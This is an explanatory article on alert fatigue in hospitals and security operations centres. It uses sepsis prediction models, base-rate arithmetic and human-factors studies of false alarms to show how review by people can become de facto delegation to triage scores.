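# Alert fatigue and de facto delegation to triage scores

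## Alerts, triage scores and the people who review them

Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts when people receive too many of them, or too many irrelevant ones. The term derives from "alarm fatigue", a problem that Pharmaceutical Press describes in aviation, nuclear power and emergency care, where alarms can sound so often that workers stop noticing them. "Alert fatigue" became a common term in medicine as hospitals moved prescribing and patient records onto computers, and security teams now use it for the excess of warnings about their networks. Some researchers explain alert fatigue as overload, meaning too much information and too little time, which is one of the models in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Others explain it as a gradual loss of sensitivity to a repeated alert. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026)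 note in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* that researchers measure alert fatigue inconsistently.

Much of the software that raises alerts also produces a triage score, a number or severity level that determines which cases staff see flagged, in what order, or whether they see them at all. A nurse, doctor or analyst still makes the formal decision. But if there are more alerts than staff have time to review, the result may be de facto delegation, in which the outcome follows the score or the system's default regardless of the merits of the case. Such scores are already routine in medicine. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give the vendor's count of 731 hospitals using a single sepsis model in real time in August 2025.

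### One patient and one score

Suppose an older man comes to an emergency department in San Diego with a cough and a fast pulse. He may be developing sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it more successfully the earlier they start. Two emergency departments in the city use a prediction model named COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes each step between a patient's record and treatment.

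Every hour a cloud platform collects his laboratory results and vital signs, along with his age, sex, other illnesses and medicines. The model, a neural network, uses these data to score his risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. The score alone does not change his care. The software raises an alert if the score reaches or exceeds a threshold set by the hospital team, which is meant to catch 80 per cent of the patients who develop sepsis. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more people who do not have it.

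If the man's score reaches the threshold, the platform writes it into his record with the main factors behind it. An alert is a message that software sends to a person when a case meets a rule or its score crosses a threshold. The sepsis alert appears only when a nurse opens the man's chart. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that sepsis treatment or workup is in progress, or that they will notify the physician immediately. The nurse can also leave the chart without answering. A nurse who chooses to notify the physician gets access to a secure chat with the physician, who decides on treatment.

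Each answer also silences the alert, for eight hours after "no infection suspected" and for twelve after either of the others. So a nurse who rules out infection at two in the afternoon will see no further sepsis alert for this man until ten at night, even if his score climbs. The software raises no pop-up for patients who are receiving comfort care only or who have already begun the hospital's standard package of sepsis treatment. It marks a case "indeterminate" when the record is too unlike the model's training data.

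Hospitals arrange these steps differently. The model that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each health system picks its own threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not an absolute probability. A score of 40 therefore does not mean a 40 per cent chance of sepsis.

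Clinical decision support is software that warns, reminds or advises clinicians from within the patient record. Much of it is simpler than a sepsis model. A drug warning, for instance, appears when a new prescription matches a rule about allergies, doses or interactions with other medicines, and need not involve a prediction or a triage score.

### One intrusion and many alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and investigates alerts. It tends to see an intrusion as a series of separate alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence in which an attacker sends an employee a tailored email, steals a password, moves from one machine to another, gains higher privileges, gathers files in one place and sends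 them out. Different tools may raise an alert at each step, over hours or weeks, and each alert may look unremarkable on its own.

The alert about an odd login on the second machine starts as raw activity records, which a detection rule compares with a suspicious pattern. If they match, the rule produces the alert, and a filter either passes it or suppresses it as probably harmless. If it passes, a ranking model scores it. The score may combine the alert's severity with the importance of the machine, the user's recent behaviour and any match with known attackers' methods. The ranking is meant to help analysts cover as much of the real threat as possible in the hours they have.

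The alert now waits for tier-1 triage, the first review, in which an analyst either closes it or escalates it. If the analyst escalates it, a more senior colleague investigates and may connect the login with the earlier email in time to stop the theft. If the analyst closes it, or nobody opens it, the attacker keeps the stolen access at least until someone notices a later sign.

A hospital pop-up interrupts a nurse who is already looking at the chart, but a SOC alert waits in a queue, where it can sit without anyone having declined to act on it. SOCs therefore need a measure that hospitals seldom use, the uninvestigated rate, which Ndichu and colleagues define as the number of alerts without an analyst's verdict divided by the number that arrived. If 1,000 alerts arrive in a shift and analysts reach a verdict on 700, the rate is 30 per cent. Analysts may have closed some of those 700 at a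 glance, so a low rate does not establish that anyone examined them.

### Four ways a case goes unweighed

In 2013 a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a teenage patient 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one, as UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) confirms. The error got past a physician who ignored the software, a pharmacist, and a nurse who trusted the software.

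According to EyeWorld's retelling of the account in a book by the UCSF physician Robert Wachter, the overdose began with a default setting that put the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. A warning appeared when the admitting physician signed the order. She had a long list of tasks and other sick children to see, took the warning for another meaningless interruption, and clicked out of it. Colleagues had told her to "just ignore the alerts", according to the AHRQ PSNet primer *Alert Fatigue* (2019), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

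Her click was an override, a person's decision to proceed against an alert or dismiss it. Prescribers override most drug warnings, often rightly. According to the same primer, clinicians should ignore the majority of these warnings because they have no clinical consequence. An alert may also repeat an earlier one or concern an exception the doctor already knows about. For these reasons, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* distinguishes overrides from fatigue, inattention and unsafe care. The override rate, the share of alerts that people override, includes both sound and careless dismissals.

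Dismissal becomes a habit when the sight of the pop-up is enough to bring on the click. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, express this in a formula. Each physician has a habit strength *H*, which starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ + α(*a*ₜ − *H*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is a small number that sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, one dismissal raises *H* to 0.1, a second raises it to 0.19, and ten in a row bring it to about 0.65. The formula does not include the reasons for a dismissal, so a physician who read ten useless alerts and rightly rejected each one ends with the same habit strength as a colleague who dismissed ten unread. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at speed, because a physician who dismisses a message within a second of it appearing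 has probably not taken it in.

When someone dismisses an alert out of habit, whatever was already in place continues. In San Francisco, the order for 39 pills stood. In Wang and colleagues' study, the alert reminded physicians that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time. If a physician dismissed it, the catheter stayed in and the reminder came back the next time the physician opened the record.

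The nurse in San Francisco, by contrast, trusted the system too much. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that the dose seemed large to her and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She then scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the screen showed 39 as the intended dose, so she gave the patient all of them. The scan could confirm what the order was, but the order itself was wrong. Her decision to rely on the screen despite her doubt was a mild and understandable case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking.

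Following alerts can become routine. If every nurse in San Diego chose "will notify" at every sepsis pop-up, and every physician responded to every notification by giving antibiotics, the alert threshold would determine who received antibiotics, even though two professionals had acted on each patient.

In a SOC, a case can also end without anyone acting on it. An unusual login may get a middling score and stay below newer, more urgent alerts until the shift ends. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope with such pressure by skimming for high severity and relying on the scores that their tools assign. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents for alert triage, cites the breach at the US retailer Target as an example of vendor alerts lost in noise. Whether an alert gets opened depends on its rank and the number of analysts on duty. One more analyst would move the cut-off further down the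 list. Unlike a threshold, this cut-off does not have to be chosen by anyone, because it depends on how many alerts the analysts can get through in their working hours.

The remaining cases never reach a reviewer. A septic patient's score may stay just under the threshold. A filter may suppress the login alert, or a program may close it. *CORTEX* describes one such system, AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. Tuttle and colleagues explain that an early false alert can also lead staff to mute the warnings for a patient who later develops sepsis, so the useful alert never appears. In each case a setting determines the outcome, whether it is the threshold, the filter's tolerance for error or the length of the mute. The person who chose that setting may have done so with great care, but chose it for a whole class of cases without seeing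 this one.

### Ignoring an alert and deferring to a score

Only some alert fatigue amounts to delegation to a score. When a prescriber dismisses a drug warning, the original order goes through. The dismissal may be careless and the patient may be harmed, but the prescriber chose the treatment when writing the order. When an alert expires unopened at the bottom of a queue, no one has made a choice about it, so its ranking determined the outcome.

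One way to tell alert fatigue from de facto delegation is to imagine changing the score while the facts of the case stay the same. A prescriber who clicks through everything will still click through the drug warning if its severity is raised. But an analyst will open the login alert if it moves to the top of the queue, because that decision depends on the score.

Whether a person dismisses an alert doesn't reliably show whether they are deferring to the score. An analyst who closes every low-severity alert unread is dismissing alerts, as the prescriber is, but is following the score exactly. Dismissing an alert also doesn't always restore a human choice. When the physician in San Francisco overrode a warning, the dose that went through was one that a default setting had multiplied. The catheter stays in for another day because of an old decision that nobody has reviewed. In both cases the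 outcome follows a default, which can displace judgement as thoroughly as a score can.

Another useful measure is reviewer discrimination, which is how much a reviewer's response differs between correct and false alerts. A reviewer who dismisses every alert has no discrimination, and neither does one who obeys every alert. Low discrimination therefore suggests that the reviewer isn't using judgement, but it doesn't show whether they are dismissing alerts or obeying them, and those problems need different remedies.

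Some delegation is open. A SOC may announce that software closes a certain kind of alert, publish the error rate it accepts and name the manager who answers for it. The policy may be unwise, but it is described accurately. De facto delegation is harder to see because the formal record shows a human decision, such as a nurse's answer, an analyst's verdict or a physician's signature on the order. The log entry can be the same whether the person considered the alert or responded by reflex. At what point does the volume of alerts make review nominal, and what evidence would show that it had?

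## Why most alerts are false: thresholds and base rates

Many of the alerts that reviewers see are false, which is normal when software looks for something rare. Even a small error rate produces many false alerts when it applies to thousands of people who are not ill, and these can easily outnumber the correct alerts about the few who are.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct:

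PPV = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The base rate *b* is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. The sensitivity *s* is the share of those cases that the software flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of cases without the condition that it flags. Instead of *f*, researchers often report specificity, which is 1 − *f*, the share of cases without the condition that the software does not flag. The numerator is the share of all cases that have the condition and are flagged. The denominator adds the false alerts, which makes it the share of all cases that are flagged.

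### One correct alert in eight

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were already using. They looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, a base rate of 6.6 per cent. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6 on the scale of 0 to 100. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives the resulting sensitivity as 33 per cent and the specificity as 83 per cent, so the false-positive rate was 17 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives:

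*s* × *b* = 0.33 × 0.066 = 0.022

*f* × (1 − *b*) = 0.17 × 0.934 = 0.159

PPV = 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.159) = 0.12

The two products add up to 0.181, which matches the 18 per cent of hospitalisations in which the model raised an alert. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (about 12 per cent) involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. It missed the other 1,709 septic patients.

The alerts did carry some information. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6 per cent overall, about 12 per cent after an alert and about 5 per cent without one. But better detection alone would not have made most alerts correct. If the model had caught every septic patient at the same false-positive rate, still only 29 per cent of alerts would have been correct. For half the alerts to be correct at the original sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have had to fall from 17 per cent to a little over 2 per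 cent.

### Eight patients or 109

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff who evaluated patients only the first time the system alerted would need to see 8 people to find one with sepsis, which is roughly 1 divided by 0.12. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a figure of 109 from the same study, which is compatible with 8 because the two figures count different things.

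The figure of 8 is calculated per patient, and an alert is correct if the patient has sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay. The figure of 109 is based on clinicians re-evaluating a patient every time the score is above the threshold, and an evaluation succeeds only if sepsis develops within the next four hours. Suppose a woman's score stays above 6 for two days before she becomes septic. With a new score every 15 minutes, she has 192 high scores. She counts as one correct alert under the per-patient rule, but under the four-hour rule only the last 16 scores count as correct and the other 176 count as false.

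Healthcare Innovation and Patient Safety Solutions also say that staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis if the system alerted only once per patient. That does not fit a PPV of 12 per cent, which implies about 8. Dividing the 38,455 hospitalisations by the 2,552 with sepsis gives 15, so it is roughly the number of patients staff would have to evaluate to find one case if they ignored the model and chose at random.

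The choice of time window can matter as much as the choice of unit. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two county emergency departments in Houston, where the model raised an alert in 7,183 visits. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a PPV of 7.6 per cent. Counting sepsis at any time during the hospital stay raised the number to 2,253 and the PPV to 31.4 per cent. But in half of those 2,253 cases the alert came after sepsis had begun, so the longer window also counted late alerts as correct.

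Tuttle and colleagues applied both kinds of count to the second version of the model at three hospitals in the Boston area. The PPV was 14.5 per cent when they counted patients, or about 6 false alerts for every correct one, and 4 per cent when they counted individual predictions, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. They argue that the per-patient method overstates a model's performance, partly because it ignores a septic patient's earlier false alarms. The per-prediction count is closer to what a nurse would see if every high score produced a pop-up. Wong and colleagues, in their 2026 study of the second version, estimated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts but leave the PPV low.

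### Moving the threshold

*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off between missed cases and false alerts for the first version of the model in 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals. Of these admissions, 1,663 (2.7 per cent) involved sepsis. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to these results.

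| Alert when the score is at least | Septic patients missed | Other patients flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 47% | 5% |
| 6 | 8% | 38% | 6% |
| 8 | 15% | 27% | 8% |
| 10 | 22% | 19% | 10% |

Moving the threshold from 5 to 10 would spare roughly 16,500 patients a false alert and miss about 280 more who had sepsis. Whether that change is worthwhile can't be worked out from Bayes' rule alone, because it depends on how much harm missed cases do, how much attention false alerts take up, and how much unnecessary treatment they lead to.

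Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, and that each health system has to strike this balance for each type of user.

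Epic was right about the trade-off, but a threshold of 6 was within its own recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising the threshold would also have increased the share of septic patients the model missed, which was already two-thirds. The threshold also cannot explain the model's low area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

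Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The model flagged these septic patients, but they did not receive antibiotics in time. They could have benefited, but they made up only about one in 38 of the patients with an alert. The other 660 correctly flagged patients received timely antibiotics anyway.

In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says the company's model alerted for 27 per cent fewer patients than common scoring methods such as SIRS, a checklist of signs of inflammation. That is a real reduction, but from a high starting point, since in North Carolina SIRS flagged 58 per cent of the patients who did not have sepsis.

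Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. In its reply, Epic pointed to earlier research in which the model had predicted sepsis accurately, and said that a low threshold would also catch some patients who were deteriorating for other reasons. Such an alert counted as false in the study, though a nurse might still find it useful. According to Singh, Epic had developed the model from cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, but did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

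The definition of sepsis affects the base rate, and so the PPV. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports sepsis in 18 per cent of hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals, based on billing codes, and a PPV of 44 per cent at a threshold of 5. One of the researchers worked for Epic. If Michigan's base rate had been 18 per cent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would have been 30 per cent instead of 12.

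Epic trained the second version, released in 2022, on Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested that version on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts, using thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity. The PPV was 11.4 per cent under Sepsis-3, 6.8 per cent under the definition for US hospital quality reporting, and 5.9 per cent under the one for public health surveillance. The quality-reporting definition had the lowest base rate, 1.2 per cent, but not the lowest PPV, because the model was better at separating patients who met it from the rest.

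### More alerts from the same model

Alert volume can jump while the model and its threshold stay the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They fixed the threshold at 6 and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, the number of patients had fallen by 35 per cent to 6,634, but daily alerts had risen by 43 per cent to 1,363.

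The share of patients with an alert had risen from 9 to 21 per cent. At the earlier rate, the smaller number of patients would have triggered only about 620 alerts a day. The researchers attribute the rise to hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. The University of Michigan, whose hospital was among the 24, paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

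The researchers did not measure how many of the extra alerts were correct. With sicker patients, the base rate may well have been higher, and the PPV could have risen along with the number of alerts. Nurses would still have had more alerts to answer while hospitals were short of staff. A hospital that sets its threshold to suit the number of people available to respond can therefore find the workload unmanageable a month later, even if it has changed nothing.

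### Alerts that repeat a doctor's suspicion

Even a correct alert may not help if staff already suspect sepsis. The first version of Epic's model used clinicians' orders, including those for antibiotics, to calculate the score. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, the order pushes the score over the threshold at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 4:00. The doctor acted first, but an evaluation that compares only the alert with the criteria would record a correct prediction almost two hours ahead, a problem researchers call label leakage.

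Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the timing of scores affects measured accuracy in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9 per cent of them with sepsis. With every score up to discharge included, the AUROC was 0.87 and the PPV 16 per cent. With only the scores from before a patient met the sepsis criteria, the figures fell to 0.62 and 8 per cent. They then also removed every score that came after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The PPV fell to 5 per cent, about the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage gave almost no information about who would develop sepsis.

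Leakage may not explain all of that fall, since the model also has fewer test results to work with early in a stay. But Schertz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the timing of alerts in North Carolina. The score reached the threshold of 8 before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a blood culture in only about 20 per cent of confirmed sepsis admissions, and it typically reached 8 about an hour after they had acted. The late timing also helps to explain why the model missed so few patients in North Carolina and so many at Michigan. Schertz and colleagues counted high scores from the entire stay when they measured sensitivity, whereas the Michigan team excluded late ones.

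Leakage makes clinicians' responses to alerts harder to interpret. A doctor loses nothing by dismissing an alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics. When a doctor appears to follow an alert, they may have chosen the treatment before it appeared, so agreeing with the score doesn't necessarily mean deferring to it.

### What later evaluations found

Most of these results concern the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues at Northwell Health (2026) pooled three studies of that version, covering 11 sites and 922,754 hospitalisations. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below the range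 Epic reported.

Two of the three studies were the Michigan ones, which cover overlapping periods at the same medical centre, so the evidence is narrower than the total suggests. The third, which Patrick Lyons and colleagues published in 2023, covered nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12 per cent of admissions, had the two lowest AUROCs. A higher base rate should raise the PPV, but at these hospitals the model barely distinguished septic patients from the rest.

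Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such a model silently on their own patients before switching on its alerts, and to set the threshold for their own purposes instead of relying on the vendor's general guidance. A threshold of 6 gave a PPV of 12 per cent in the first Michigan study and 8 per cent in the second, where sepsis was less common, although the AUROCs were similar.

The second version outperformed the first at every site in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. Its AUROC at four health systems was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. It also seems less dependent on clinicians' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they removed scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate order.

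Most of its alerts were still false. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of septic patients, the PPV at the four health systems ranged from 13 to 26 per cent. Two of the systems show how strongly the base rate affects PPV. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a lower false-positive rate than Oregon Health & Science University (4 per cent against 12) but also a lower PPV (20 per cent against 26), because sepsis occurred in 1.8 per cent of the encounters studied at MetroHealth and 6.4 per cent of those in Oregon.

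### One malicious event in 10,000

Security software looks for attacks, which are much rarer than sepsis. In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to intrusion detection and argued that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

Suppose a network produces a million events a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. A detector with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate will flag 99 of the 100 malicious events and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of its 10,098 alerts, 99 are correct, a PPV of about 1 per cent. This detector is far more accurate than any version of the sepsis model, but a much smaller share of its alerts are correct.

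Perfect sensitivity would add only one correct alert a day. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the PPV to about 9 per cent, and cutting it to 0.01 per cent would make about half the alerts correct. A SOC can accept some loss of sensitivity to make such cuts, because an intrusion usually involves several malicious events and analysts may need to notice only one. It can also filter out familiar harmless activity before it reaches the detector, which raises the base rate among the remaining events.

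Without such measures, an analyst who closed all 10,098 alerts unread would be correct on about 99 per cent of them but would miss every malicious event the detector had caught.

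## How people respond to alarms that are usually false

An analyst who knows that 99 in 100 alerts are false is unlikely to treat the next one as an emergency. Psychologists have studied this reaction since the 1980s, first with volunteers in laboratories and later with nurses on hospital wards. Their usual term, "alarm," covers both on-screen alerts and bedside monitor sounds.

### Compliance and reliance

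In papers published in 2001 and 2004, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm system. Compliance means acting as the alarm indicates when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. A nurse who examines every patient with a sepsis alert is complying, and a nurse who stops looking for sepsis in patients without an alert is relying.

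Compliance should depend on the PPV, because that is the chance that an alarm is correct. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cases without an alarm in which the condition is absent. False alarms lower the PPV and missed cases lower the NPV, so someone who used exactly the right evidence would comply less after false alarms and rely less after missed cases.

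When a condition is rare, an alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV) can differ widely. Epic's sepsis model had a PPV of only 12 per cent at Michigan but an NPV of about 95 per cent. A nurse who assumed that patients without an alert did not have sepsis would usually have been right, mostly because 93 per cent of the hospitalisations were free of sepsis, but would have missed two-thirds of the septic patients.

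Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are independent. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that gave spoken warnings. Over 80 trials, the perfect aid announced all 40 failures with no false alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid also announced all 40 but added 32 false alarms, so 56 per cent of its alarms were correct. The miss-prone aid announced only 8 of the 40 failures and raised no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

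False alarms slowed the students down. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure with the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds with no aid. Misses did not have this effect, and students responded in 0.37 seconds when the miss-prone aid sounded. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have checked the gauge before responding, since they agreed with 93 per cent of the correct alarms but only 35 per cent of the false ones.

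As Meyer's account predicts, students whose aid missed failures relied on it less. They watched the gauge more closely, and their tracking suffered. Tracking also suffered in the group with false alarms, although their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent. Before any alarm or failure, this group's average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group whose aid missed failures and no more than 131 in the other two groups. With seven or eight students in each group, the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. Still, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

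False alarms may harm people's general trust more than misses do because people notice a false alarm at once but may discover a miss late or never. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, made both kinds of error equally visible. For each blurred image, sixty students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", looked for the digit 3, and then learned whether they had been right. When 95 per cent of red cues were correct, students relied on the green ones. When only 75 per cent of red cues were correct, they stopped relying on green cues altogether, although 90 per cent of green cues were correct in both groups. Errors in the green cues had no effect on compliance with the red ones. The difference in visibility therefore does not fully explain why false alarms do more harm.

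The students were also worse at telling threats from non-threats than they would have been if they had always followed the cue. Distrusting the cue hurt their performance more than looking at the blurred images themselves helped it. A human check improves on an alarm only if the person has useful information of their own and gives it about the right weight.

False alarms do not always do more harm than misses. In a flight simulation reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), pilots complied less with alarms as false alarms became more common, but a system with four false alarms for every miss still improved their performance overall.

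### The cry-wolf effect

When false alarms make people respond less to later alarms, researchers call it the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made it a research subject with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then made the threat again. The volunteers showed weaker bodily signs of fear the second time. But Breznitz measured fear, and people can stop fearing an alarm and still check it.

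Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were correct 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of correct alarms, a pattern called probability matching. If they expected three alarms in four to be correct, they answered about three in four. The rest answered either all alarms or none. Bliss (1993) reports in his dissertation on the same students, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the alarm's urgency and the main task's difficulty also modestly changed response rates.

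Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are correct, even though it looks like careful selection. Suppose 75 per cent of alarms are correct and a student answers 75 per cent of them at random. The student will correctly answer 56 per cent of all alarms (0.75 × 0.75) and correctly ignore 6 per cent (0.25 × 0.25), a total of about 62 per cent. Answering every alarm would be right 75 per cent of the time. When only 25 per cent are correct, ignoring every alarm has the same advantage over matching, as long as a missed event is no worse than a wasted response.

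An override rate does not by itself show whether staff are dismissing the right alerts. If 88 per cent of sepsis alerts are false and staff dismiss 88 per cent of all alerts, they may be dismissing only the false ones. They could also reach that rate by dismissing alerts at random, in which case they would dismiss about 88 per cent of the correct alerts too.

People respond to alarms very differently when they can check them. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) reported four experiments with 256 participants and alarms that were correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. When participants could not check the alarms and at most half were correct, most participants left many unanswered. The cry-wolf effect was much smaller when they could compare the alarm with other data, even if checking took more effort. This result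 changed when participants also had another task to do. People will apparently tolerate many false alarms if they can find out which ones are false and have enough spare attention to check.

The effect may also become much stronger when the share of correct alarms falls below a certain level. Manzey and colleagues recount a 1995 study in which David Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were correct, but were clearly slower at 25 per cent. Most of the sepsis alerts in the previous section are correct less than 25 per cent of the time.

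Small changes in accuracy have smaller effects than large ones. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants received advice on whether to put down salt before a freezing night. For one group, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64 per cent), and for another, 38 of 56 were (68 per cent). The second group trusted the warnings less and followed the advice less often, but the effect was moderate.

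### The point at which an aid stops helping

In a 2007 review, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to be better than none. They put the threshold at about 70 per cent. Below that, people on average did worse with the aid than without it. The false-alarm-prone aid in the joystick experiment, which was right in 48 of 80 trials (60 per cent), fits this estimate. Students who used it detected failures less accurately than students who had no aid.

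Reliability here means the share of all diagnoses that are correct, including those that raise no alert, so the 70 per cent figure cannot serve as a minimum PPV. At Michigan the sepsis model classified about 80 per cent of hospitalisations correctly, well above the crossover, although only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. A program that never raised an alert would have classified 93 per cent correctly. Laboratory tasks often hide this problem because they make the event common, sometimes present in half of cases. The review supports the idea that a poor aid can be worse than none, but it doesn't establish where that limit lies for a particular hospital.

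### Nurses and bedside monitors

Field researchers have looked for a dose-response relation, in which more useless alarms lead to slower responses. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, with up to six cameras in a room. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Many alarms were accurate but needed no action. In intensive care, about 76 per cent correctly reported the child's condition but only 13 per cent were actionable. On the ward, 39 per cent were correct and 1 per cent actionable.

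The researchers then timed how long nurses took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The response times below come from their statistical model.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
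| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

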